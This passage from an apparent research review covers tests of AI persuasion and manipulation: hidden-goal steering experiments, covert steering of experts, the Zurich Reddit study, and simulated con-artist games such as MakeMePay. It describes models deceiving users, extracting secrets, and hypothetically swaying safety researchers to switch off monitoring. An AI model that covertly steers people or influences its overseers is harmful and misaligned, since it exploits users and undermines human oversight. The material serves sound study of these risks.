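The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to favor the risky fund. The researchers call it explicit steering when the model was also told to manipulate the person, and non-explicit steering when it wasn't.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, for example, 435 people in the card group initially preferred the fund that the cards argued against. Of these, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds of switching were 153 ÷ 282, or 0.54. Among people who talked to the explicitly steered model, 327 switched and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. The odds ratio is therefore 3.44. The share of people who switched nearly doubled, from 35% to 65%, so the ratio doesn't mean that people were 3.44 times as likely to switch.

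In the table, a ratio of 1 means the model did exactly as well as the cards. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that chance is unlikely to explain. "Strengthened" means that someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement.

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | Explicit | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
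| Strengthened their view | Non-explicit | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Switched sides | Explicit | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| Switched sides | Non-explicit | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Explicit | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| Gave up or staked money | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

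Opinions changed more than behaviour. On public policy, the explicitly steered model persuaded about 49% of the people who initially disagreed with it to switch sides, while the cards persuaded 31%. But 14.7% of the people who talked to the model donated money, compared with 12.1% of those who read the cards, a gap that could be due to chance. A developer who measured only opinions would therefore get a more alarming result than one who measured donations.

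The finance results are the largest, but they are hard to interpret as manipulation. The researchers suggest that a conversation may have let people explore the technical details more deeply than the cards did. Someone who moves money into a risky fund because she now understands it better counts the same in the odds ratio as someone the model frightened or misled.

Results also varied by country on every measure. In the public policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more willing to act than British or American ones, although their existing views strengthened less. A developer that tests only in Britain, as Google did in its Gemini 3 Pro assessment, could easily misjudge a model's effect on people elsewhere.

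That assessment is also the clearest link between this kind of research and a release decision. Akbulut and colleagues say their paper expands on the methods and results Google published when it found Gemini 3 Pro below its alert threshold. The other studies in this section have no apparent link to a release decision, and most examine models already in public use.

### Manipulative techniques and their effects

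In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. A fallible model judge counted the cues, but its errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. If manipulative techniques changed people's minds, the explicitly steered model should have been clearly more persuasive.

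On public policy, none of the four outcomes differed reliably between explicit and non-explicit steering. About 49% of opponents switched sides with explicit steering and 46% without it, and the donation rates were 14.7% and 14.6%. Across all three topics, only three of twelve comparisons showed a reliable difference. Explicit steering strengthened more people's views in finance and health, and it made more people switch sides in health.

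Those three differences don't show that the techniques worked, because the researchers counted techniques only in the public policy conversations. In health, people also rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and more helpful. It may have persuaded more of them because it was less dull. The instructions also differed in that only the non-explicit version told the model not to deceive.

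The public policy experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With roughly 500 opponents in each group, the gap of 3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points. The data are consistent with the techniques winning over 9 more people in every hundred, or with slightly repelling people. The finding therefore rules out a large advantage for the more manipulative model on this topic, but it doesn't show that the techniques had no effect.

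When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their views or act, but they were more likely to change their views when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the cause may run the other way, since a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The researchers also checked many combinations without correcting for the number of checks, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

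*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller but more direct test of the same question. The 233 participants were given imaginary problems about what to buy or how to handle an emotional conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot. One chatbot was meant to help, one had hidden instructions to steer people towards a harmful option, and one had the same instructions plus a list of established psychological tactics.

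The tactics did not produce more harmful choices. In the emotional cases, people moved to a harmful option 42.3% of the time with the chatbot that had only a hidden aim and 41.5% of the time with the one that also had the tactics. In the financial cases, both figures were close to 60%. People moved to a harmful option much less often with the helpful chatbot, in 12.8% of the emotional cases and either 28% or 36% of the financial ones (the paper's abstract and results section contain different figures).

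The tactics may have made the financial chatbot's hidden aim easier to notice. About 29% of the people who encountered them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still found the chatbot helpful.

Sabour and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence of manipulation than most studies because they decided in advance which options were harmful. But each combination of chatbot and topic had fewer than 40 participants on average, and none of them stood to lose anything. The manipulative chatbots also look stronger than they would if compared with no chatbot, because they were compared with a helpful one. The helpful chatbot moved people to the best option in about 32% of the financial cases, compared with around 5% for the manipulative ones, so part of the measured harm is the absence of good advice.

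Manipulative techniques can still work well in other settings. In the companion-app experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, tactics such as guilt kept people chatting after they had said goodbye. Pressure may work much better for keeping an annoyed person in a chat for another minute than for changing her mind about facial recognition. Propensity might predict efficacy for some goals and not for others, but nobody has yet tested enough goals to know which.

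Testers can count a model's manipulative techniques easily and without volunteers, but the count is a poor guide to how much the model can influence people. A high count is worrying in itself because it means the model is treating its users badly. A model with a low count can still do harm. The non-explicitly steered model used manipulative cues in fewer than one response in eleven, yet it persuaded far more opponents than the cards did.

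### Models compared with skilled human persuaders

The UK government has paid for much of the research on persuasion in general. Its AI Security Institute has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in two years, according to the institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). In an earlier talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, institute researcher Anna Gausen put the number at almost 100,000, with about 77,000 of them in a single study of political persuasion published in 2025.

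In that study, as the UK AI Security Institute describes it, people talked with one of 19 models across three experiments. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that attitudes moved by around 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, and that a conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Simon also reports that the best strategy was to pack answers with facts, and that tailoring them to the person's attitudes and background made little difference, despite years of worry about personalised propaganda.

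The institute also took small models that anyone can download and trained them to persuade. Gausen reports that this made them as persuasive as the most advanced models. This is a problem for testing before release, because a developer could find a small model unpersuasive and publish it, and someone else could then train it to persuade.

Models also differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Such experiments can help a developer check whether a new release is more persuasive than the last, but a ranking alone doesn't show what level of persuasiveness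 is too high.

Comparing models with skilled people gives a more natural standard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

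The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to semi-finalists and champions of international debating competitions. To help the debaters do well, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research each, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters could later practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

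| Persuader | Shift in attitude compared with neutral chat | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Speed and volume explain much of the advantage. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages to match, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

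Most of this evidence is about persuasion, because the researchers told the models to win people over with information. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel lied to. An honest model and a dishonest one could therefore get similar scores on a test that measures only attitude change. To tell them apart, an evaluator would also have to check whether the models' claims were true, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

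In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the model increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. This is strong evidence that the model can change what people do, though people give away pennies much more easily than savings, and a donation to a real charity does the donor no harm.

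In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Few earlier studies had followed up after so long. Among the 2,782 people who answered about the policy issues, most of them ten months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, four and a half months later, neither group was more generous with a new bonus than the control group.

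The models' advantage over skilled people was real but mostly short-lived, so a political campaign would have to keep talking to people or time its conversations well to benefit from it.

### Evidence closer to manipulation

An honest campaigner could have done most of what the models did in those experiments. A few other studies test things that an honest campaigner would not do, such as spreading conspiracy theories, extracting secrets or pushing a hidden preference.

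In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. People rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked them, and they came away with more trust in AI.

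Truth did have some advantages. Debunking caused more of the largest changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the damage from the false arguments. Debunking also strongly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while promoting the theories had little effect on them. These conversations would therefore be less useful to a propagandist who wants people to pass a message on than the changes in belief suggest.

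The same study suggests a partial safeguard against manipulation. When Costello and colleagues told a model to give only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracies fell dramatically. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A developer could apply an accuracy rule like this without stopping its model from writing cover letters. The rule would do less against manipulation that relies on guilt or on true but one-sided facts, and anyone running their own copy of a model could leave it out.

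The closest evidence on social engineering comes from the AI Security Institute's games of deception, in which about 16,000 people had an incentive to keep information from their partner if the partner was an AI. Gausen says that the models were "superhuman" at extracting the secrets, though she gives no success rates. Attackers who call IT help desks also try to deceive people into giving up information. But the experiments don't show how often a model would obtain a real password, because losing a secret in a game does no real harm and help-desk staff have procedures to follow.

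The institute has also studied emotional attachment in 3,500 people who used chatbots for a month. The researchers adjusted the models internally so that some sought a closer relationship than others. Over the month, people wanted more of the AI's company but enjoyed it less. They became most attached to models that made a moderate effort to form a relationship, rather than to those that tried hardest. Emotional conversations lifted people's mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit. The finding that dependence can grow while enjoyment falls is relevant to romance scams, but the study didn't test whether a model could exploit the attachment, for instance by asking for money.

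Anthropic's October 2026 experiment comes closest to the case of an AI that influences the people working with it. Fifty people with experience in causal inference (working out causes from data) used the company's coding assistant to analyse a fictional farming co-operative and decide whether it should expand or close a paid advice service (Wright, 2026, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*). Along the way, they made several smaller judgement calls, such as whether a large farm should count for more than a small one.

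For each decision, Anthropic flipped a coin to choose which option the assistant would favour, and did not tell the participants. This replaced a control group, because people would have agreed with the assistant about half the time if it had no influence. They agreed 86% of the time, which is what we would expect if its recommendation determined 72% of the choices and people agreed with it by chance in half of the rest. When people had already leaned towards the other option, they changed their minds in 60% of cases.

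In a later survey, 77% of the participants justified their decisions with reasoning the assistant had given them, and only 15% named the assistant as an influence. Six worked out that the experiment was about AI's influence on decisions, but none of them suspected the coin.

This may not count as manipulation. The assistant had a hidden preference, but Wright does not describe it as using pressure or false claims, and when a decision is close, it may be sensible to accept a reasonable suggestion. Most participants also had no reason to care about an imaginary co-operative. People who knew farming, or who had to live with the decision, might have resisted more. The experiment does show that a model may not need to manipulate experts to steer them. Dassanayake and colleagues imagined a misaligned model winning over safety researchers through months of careful effort, but much of that effort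 might be unnecessary if the researchers routinely accept its advice on technical choices.

Advice on how to weight farms differs greatly from a request to switch off a monitoring system, and nobody has tested whether findings about the first apply to the second. Participants in this experiment also had no colleague to consult and no security rule telling them to refuse.

### Whether laboratory persuasion becomes real influence

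The strongest reason to doubt that these effects matter is that researchers paid participants for their attention. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in the same article that getting someone's attention or changing a view they already hold is harder than being persuasive. His argument against alarm is mainly about persuasion, which he distinguishes from manipulation.

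Cost estimates partly support Simon. He cites a paper by Zhongren Chen and others, which estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign, but it wouldn't transform an election by itself.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise similar doubts about their own results. Their participants typically chatted for 14 minutes, which is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. In mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message often matters more than how good it is. They also point out that platforms can require users to prove who they are, which would stop some persuasive models from reaching their targets.

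The best test of this argument so far is a field experiment on everyday chatbot use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla et al., 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

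Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

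This evidence is important partly because the persuasion was covert. Under definitions that treat hidden influence as a sign of manipulation, the treatment with the weaker effect was manipulative, while the one with the stronger effect was ordinary argument. This doesn't show that hidden influence is always weak, because the chatbot had to wait until someone raised the subject, and most people probably don't discuss any particular economic policy with a chatbot very often. The effect may have been small because people resisted the arguments or because they rarely encountered them.

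The distinction hardly matters for a company that quietly biases a general-purpose chatbot, since its users would bring up the subject just as seldom. A shift of 1 point could still matter if the chatbot has a hundred million users and an election is close. But it is a small effect for eight weeks of trying, and the open conversation's larger effect would presumably fade over the following months, as the effects in the other experiments did.

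Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that laboratory results have not carried over outside the laboratory. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue champion debaters. He reasons that if this gave them great power over public opinion, somebody should have seen it working by now, and he finds no evidence that anyone has. When the UK AI Security Institute described its 2025 study, it likewise reported little evidence of malicious AI persuasion at scale.

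The argument is fairly persuasive for mass politics, where pollsters would probably notice a large effect. It is weaker for anything smaller or more secret. People running a covert campaign would try to leave no trace, and researchers would struggle to separate its effect from everything else that happened before a vote. Campaigns have also only recently begun to use AI for two-way conversations, so results have had little time to appear.

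There is already some real-world evidence of deception. The AI Security Institute cites reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, as well as extremist groups that use AI to expand their recruitment. The institute adds that these examples don't show how effective the AI was, since people committed similar frauds before chatbots existed. But a false job applicant needs to deceive only one employer, so a campaign's failure to sway millions of voters is very weak evidence about whether he would succeed.

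Simon's bottleneck, attention, also matters less in these cases. A job applicant already has the interviewer's attention, and a caller to a help desk has the attention of the person who answers. An engineer who works with a model all day is paying attention to it before any attempt to persuade her. The large experiments have mostly studied strangers talking about politics, where attention is scarce and the effect fades. The experiment most relevant to experts taking advice from a model at work had 50 participants and used an imaginary farm as its setting.

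## What research ethics allows a manipulation test to do

The volunteers in these experiments risked small sums of money at most, and often nothing, partly because of research ethics. An evaluator can let a model wreck a test server but cannot let it manipulate a volunteer into giving up her pension, which might explain why developers test for manipulation less than for technical exploits.

### The rules for experiments on people

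*The Belmont Report*, issued by a US national commission in 1979, sets out the best-known principles of research ethics: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who are less able to decide. Beneficence means doing no harm, and keeping possible harms small and benefits large. Justice concerns who bears the burden of research. The report's examples of injustice include the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor black men and withheld effective treatment long after it was generally available.

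Informed consent follows from respect for persons. People must have enough information, understand it and agree freely. A manipulation test has trouble with the information, since a volunteer who hears that a chatbot will try to frighten her into choosing the worse supplement will be on her guard. The commission allowed researchers to keep part of a study secret, but only if:

- the secrecy is truly necessary for the research, and not just convenient;
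- the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal;
- the researchers have an adequate plan, where appropriate, for debriefing people, which means telling them afterwards what really happened.

Researchers may never hide a risk to get someone to take part, and they must answer direct questions about the research truthfully. Answering truthfully could be awkward in a manipulation test, because a suspicious volunteer may well ask the chatbot itself whether it has a hidden aim.

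In the experiments for *The Hidden Puppet Master*, chatbots had incentives that participants did not know about. The researchers called this "authorized deception". They obtained consent, excluded extreme or illegal harms, and revealed each chatbot's incentive at the end.

A committee, which American universities call an institutional review board, normally reviews such a plan before anyone takes part. Some studies go through several such reviews. An Oxford committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute both approved the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The same two institutions and a committee at MIT approved *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the study with about 77,000 participants.

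Companies can also set up their own ethics boards. Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee supervised the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Independent academics chair it, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, since the company wants the results. In the United States, the federal rules on human subjects mainly cover research that the government conducts or funds, so a company that pays for its own experiments often follows those rules by choice.

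### The argument that tests must extrapolate

These rules seem to create a basic problem for manipulation tests, because capability thresholds concern severe harm and a test is not allowed to cause it. The evaluator can observe only mild effects and has to extrapolate from them. Akbulut and colleagues accept this limit. They point out that the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only when these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm", and say they measured lesser outcomes mainly because inflicting real harm on participants would be indefensible.

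Thresholds concern severe harm, but the harm to each person need not be severe. A voter who changes her mind about a tax suffers nothing that an ethics committee would forbid, and the danger comes from how many voters change their minds. An engineer who approves a model's request in an exercise loses nothing either, although the same approval in real life might let the model escape. In both cases, researchers can observe the whole effect on the individual and need to extrapolate only its consequences. Fraud is different because losing one's savings is itself the severe harm. Research ethics therefore limits tests of fraud and emotional dependence much more than tests of political persuasion.

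The commission came close to banning tests that could cause severe harm, but it did allow some serious risk. It told review committees to be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification, and accepted that benefits to others can sometimes justify a risk to the participant. In medical challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or a drug, and *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) applies the same term to social research. But the volunteer in a medical trial knows which disease she will get. In a manipulation test she usually cannot know in advance what will happen, so the limit on undisclosed risks applies, and the evaluator may not expose her to a larger risk while hiding it from her.

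Every dangerous-capability evaluation involves some extrapolation. In a cyber test, the model is allowed to destroy a machine because the owner has supplied it for that purpose and can restore it, but the evaluator still has to guess how the model would do against a defended company. In a biology test, volunteers grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, and the evaluator has to guess whether they could also handle the real one.

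A biologist can remove the danger from a test and leave much of the task as hard as before. Someone who can't keep cells alive will fail with a harmless virus just as they would with a lethal one. In a manipulation test, the danger is part of what makes the task hard, because people guard their savings more carefully than a $3 bonus. Lowering the stakes to protect a volunteer therefore probably makes her easier to persuade. But it might instead make her harder to persuade, since someone who is really in debt or in love may be desperate to believe a lie. So an evaluator can't be sure whether a low-stakes test overstates or understates the danger.

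### How Google DeepMind kept its tests harmless

Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, investment funds and supplements, so nobody could lose savings in a bad fund or fall ill from a pill. The bonuses at stake were also small, and the worst loss the researchers described to American and British investors was 50 cents or 50p. The researchers said a replay of past market data would decide the returns, but they never ran it, and they told participants so in the compulsory debriefing.

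These inventions also make the debriefing more effective. Once a participant learns that a supplement never existed, her opinion of it no longer matters. But the political topics were real, and included work requirements for Medicaid and police use of facial recognition. A participant could have kept a changed opinion on Medicaid even after learning how the model had persuaded her.

Researchers could raise the stakes considerably without breaking any of these rules. They could give each volunteer $200, make clear that it is hers to keep, and let the model try to talk her out of it. At worst, she would leave with what she had when she arrived. Testing the 1,366 people needed to tell a 10% success rate from a 15% one would cost $273,200 in bonuses, which a frontier developer can afford. Repeating the experiment with $2 and $20 would show how quickly the success rate changed as the stakes rose,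 making the extrapolation much more reliable. It would still be imperfect, because people give up a windfall more readily than money they have earned. A committee might also worry that $200 would tempt poorer people to take part against their better judgement, which the commission called undue influence.

King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google is exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

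### The people who are hardest to include

People who are grieving, isolated, very young or losing their memory are good targets for a swindler, but an ethical researcher has good reason to leave them out of a study. The commission warned against choosing subjects for their "manipulability" and wanted researchers to recruit adults before children.

The obstacles differ by group. Children generally need a parent's permission to take part, and few parents would let a chatbot manipulate their child. A person with dementia may soon forget having agreed to the study, and may also forget the debriefing but keep the false belief the study gave them. The debriefing might be the most painful part of the study for a widow who has spent three weeks confiding in a sympathetic chatbot.

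These rules still allow some research with vulnerable people. The commission asked researchers to show that including them is appropriate, and made some allowance for research directly about the condition that makes them vulnerable. It also recorded the objection that a strict ban on risky research with children would rule out work that could greatly benefit children later. A study of how chatbots exploit loneliness could meet the commission's standard if the exposure was brief and mild, but an ethics committee would probably never approve a convincing fake romance with someone recently bereaved.

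A partial solution is to measure vulnerability among ordinary adult volunteers. Most large samples include some people who are lonely or anxious, though not in crisis. If a model's influence on these volunteers rises steadily with loneliness, it is probably stronger still on people too isolated for researchers to recruit. If it doesn't rise, the evaluator has learned less, because a crisis may affect judgement in ways that everyday loneliness does not.

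### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich tested persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), argued that laboratory experiments could not settle how persuasive models are in real life, partly because paid volunteers know someone is watching them.

The team chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to the writer of an argument that makes them reconsider. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, a model judge picked one through a knockout tournament, and the team posted it under a made-up user name. Some replies drew on the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed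 from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Model with personal details | 18% |
| Model without personal details | 17% |
| Model trained to imitate successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The gap is large, but the team had to drop 583 of the 1,061 posts it commented on because they were later deleted. The human figure also includes every casual remark that directly answered a post, while the models posted only the best of 16 drafts. The team did compare the models with experienced users who had earned many deltas, and estimated that the personalised replies did better than 98% of those users.

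Some of the models' success may have come from lies about who was speaking. The forum's moderators reported that accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *META* (2025). The team also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to instructions quoted in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

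A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules fully. The team told users nothing until the experiment was over, and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed bots. The moderators say the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the team switched to personalised ones without going back for approval.

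The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told users in April. The principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first opposed suppressing the results because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. It then told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised. The university also said that the lead researcher had left before the study began, so the researchers were responsible. Its committee promised to review studies more strictly and consult online communities.

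Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, wrote on Bluesky that deceiving people without their consent is not "low risk", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must tell people about even low risks.

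The team argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. That might justify hiding which comments came from a model, but it is a much weaker reason for hiding the whole study from the moderators, who say they gladly help researchers who ask first. Although the moderators also say they would have refused this request, a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

Breaking the rules made the experiment more realistic, in that nobody knew a researcher was watching, but the stakes were no higher than in a laboratory. Users had invited people to change their minds, and the measured outcome was a symbol on a website. The team also could not ask users what had persuaded them without revealing the study. The experiment therefore came no closer to measuring severe harm than those the team criticised.

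Individual consent may also be too narrow a standard for experiments in public places. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments that the team's accounts left behind, argues that such a study can harm a community as well as its members. It suggests consulting the community and banning false identities. If members of a forum come to suspect each other of being bots, the forum is worse off even if no single member was hurt.

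Some field experiments without full consent are easier to defend. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) added fake stars and downloads to little-known software projects to see whether apparent popularity would attract users. The researchers collected no personal data, did not change the code and kept the deception brief. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), the researchers identified their accounts as research bots, but only on the profile pages, and admitted that some people may not have noticed. In July 2026, by contrast, nobody at the AI Security Institute had planned for a model to deceive the maintainers of a real software project, so no committee had weighed the risk to them.

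### Tests that the rules would allow

Workplace phishing drills are the closest manipulation testing comes to using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. A company sends its staff a fake phishing email and counts who clicks. The link leads nowhere, but an employee who believes the email is real protects her password as carefully as usual, so the drill removes the harm without making the deception easier. A developer could have the tested model write the emails or telephone the help desk, and compare its results with those of a professional tester.

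An employer's permission does not replace each employee's consent, and staff may find it hard to refuse their boss. Researchers could ask for volunteers months ahead and promise never to show managers anyone's results. Warning staff that a drill will come within six months should not spoil the test much, because they know that real phishing emails may arrive at any time. Ethics committees would probably still reject the cruellest messages a criminal would be willing to send, such as a fake redundancy notice.

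Researchers can also warn volunteers in general terms. The consent form for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) included a warning that information in the study might be inaccurate. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and those who heard false arguments received a corrective debriefing. MIT's committee classed the experiments as exempt, a US category for low-risk research that doesn't need full review. Because a warning probably makes people more sceptical, a low score in such a test is weak reassurance, though a high score is worrying.

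A trial lasting months could show what a model does to people who come to trust it. To keep volunteers safe, researchers would need a stopping rule, set in advance, for when to end the experiment for one person or for everyone. They might check each week how much volunteers sleep, spend and see their friends, and withdraw anyone who passes a set limit. This prevents the worst outcomes, which the evaluator most wants to know about, but the share of people who reach the limit is itself a result. If, hypothetically, 2% of volunteers using an ordinary chatbot reached it and 8% of those using a manipulative one did, the evaluator would have good evidence of danger without letting anyone come to serious harm.

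The severe harm in real fraud cases has already happened, so studying them hurts nobody further if researchers protect the victims' privacy. But these cases come too late to test an unreleased model, they lack a control group, and many victims never report the crime. They may be most useful for calibrating experiments. Suppose police records show that a scam script takes money from 1 in 200 people who receive it, and that the same script persuades 1 in 10 volunteers to give up a small bonus. The experiment then overstates real success by a factor of 20. If a new model persuades 2 in 10 volunteers, a first guess is that it would defraud 1 in 100 real targets. Even a rough ratio would be better than none, though it might not hold for a different kind of scam.

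### How much of the shortage ethics explains

Nobody has measured whether a model can take a lonely person's life savings, because the test would be unethical. Ethical limits also make some tests weaker than they could be. Akbulut and colleagues could give their model more aggressive instructions with simulated participants than was acceptable with people, so the human results may understate what the model can do. Ethical review also makes human studies take longer.

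Research ethics does not explain why most developers have no threshold for manipulation, or why xAI relies on a word game. Ethics committees have approved studies that used hidden aims, invented charities and arguments for conspiracy theories, with thousands of participants and in one case tens of thousands. A developer could run similar studies on its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave other reasons for not tracking persuasion.

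Ethics better explains why a threshold is hard to set. A developer can learn from tests on consenting volunteers that its new model wins twice as many donations as the last one, but not how many people would lose their pensions as a result of that increase. The commission advises asking whether a study needs human subjects at all. For tests too harsh for volunteers, following that advice could mean using simulated victims, if they behave enough like real people.

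## How tests with simulated victims are built and scored

A simulated victim is a language model that plays the person whom the tested model tries to influence. Evaluators can use it to test tactics that would be too harsh to try on a volunteer, and they don't need consent forms or debriefings. They can also run a thousand conversations and repeat them with the next release of the tested model. This makes manipulation testing nearly as fast and cheap as running a capture-the-flag suite.

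In MakeMePay, a game that OpenAI made public, one model plays a con artist and another plays the "mark", who has just received $100. The con artist succeeds if the mark hands over money. Other tests use the same basic design but change the goal, the victim or the scoring.

### From the goal to the score

The evaluator begins by giving the tested model a goal. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes a test in which the model is told that it is a successful con artist and must manipulate the other party into paying. The goals are more specific in SE-VSim, a simulation of social engineering on professional networks such as LinkedIn, which Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*. They told the attacker to pose as a recruiter, a funding agency or a journalist and extract personal details, financial information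 or intellectual property. They also generated harmless conversations for comparison by keeping the role and removing the malicious aim.

The victim then needs a character and something to lose. OpenAI gives its victim $100 and tells it to use the money rationally. Kumarage and colleagues gave each victim a personality based on psychologists' "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Alongside their human experiments, Akbulut and colleagues ran simulated conversations with a victim that knew either a lot or a little about the topic and either challenged advice or tended to accept it. Such instructions can largely determine the result, because a victim told to accept advice will probably do so even when the persuader is clumsy.

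Limiting the number of turns keeps costs down and gives every model the same chance. SE-VSim conversations end after ten turns, which favours quick requests over the slow trust-building that many real frauds depend on. Kumarage and colleagues partly allow for this by counting an attack as a partial success if it builds trust that the attacker could exploit later.

Finally, the evaluator needs a rule for success. A program can check some outcomes. In MakeMePay, the mark pays by writing a tag that contains the amount, so a program can find the tag and read the number. This rule misses cases where the mark mentions a sum without writing the tag. When Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) reran the game on fifteen models in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, they used an extra language model to work out the amount in those cases. In MakeMeSay, the codeword game that xAI also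 uses, a program detects whether the victim has said the codeword, and a model judge decides whether the victim's guess at the end identifies it.

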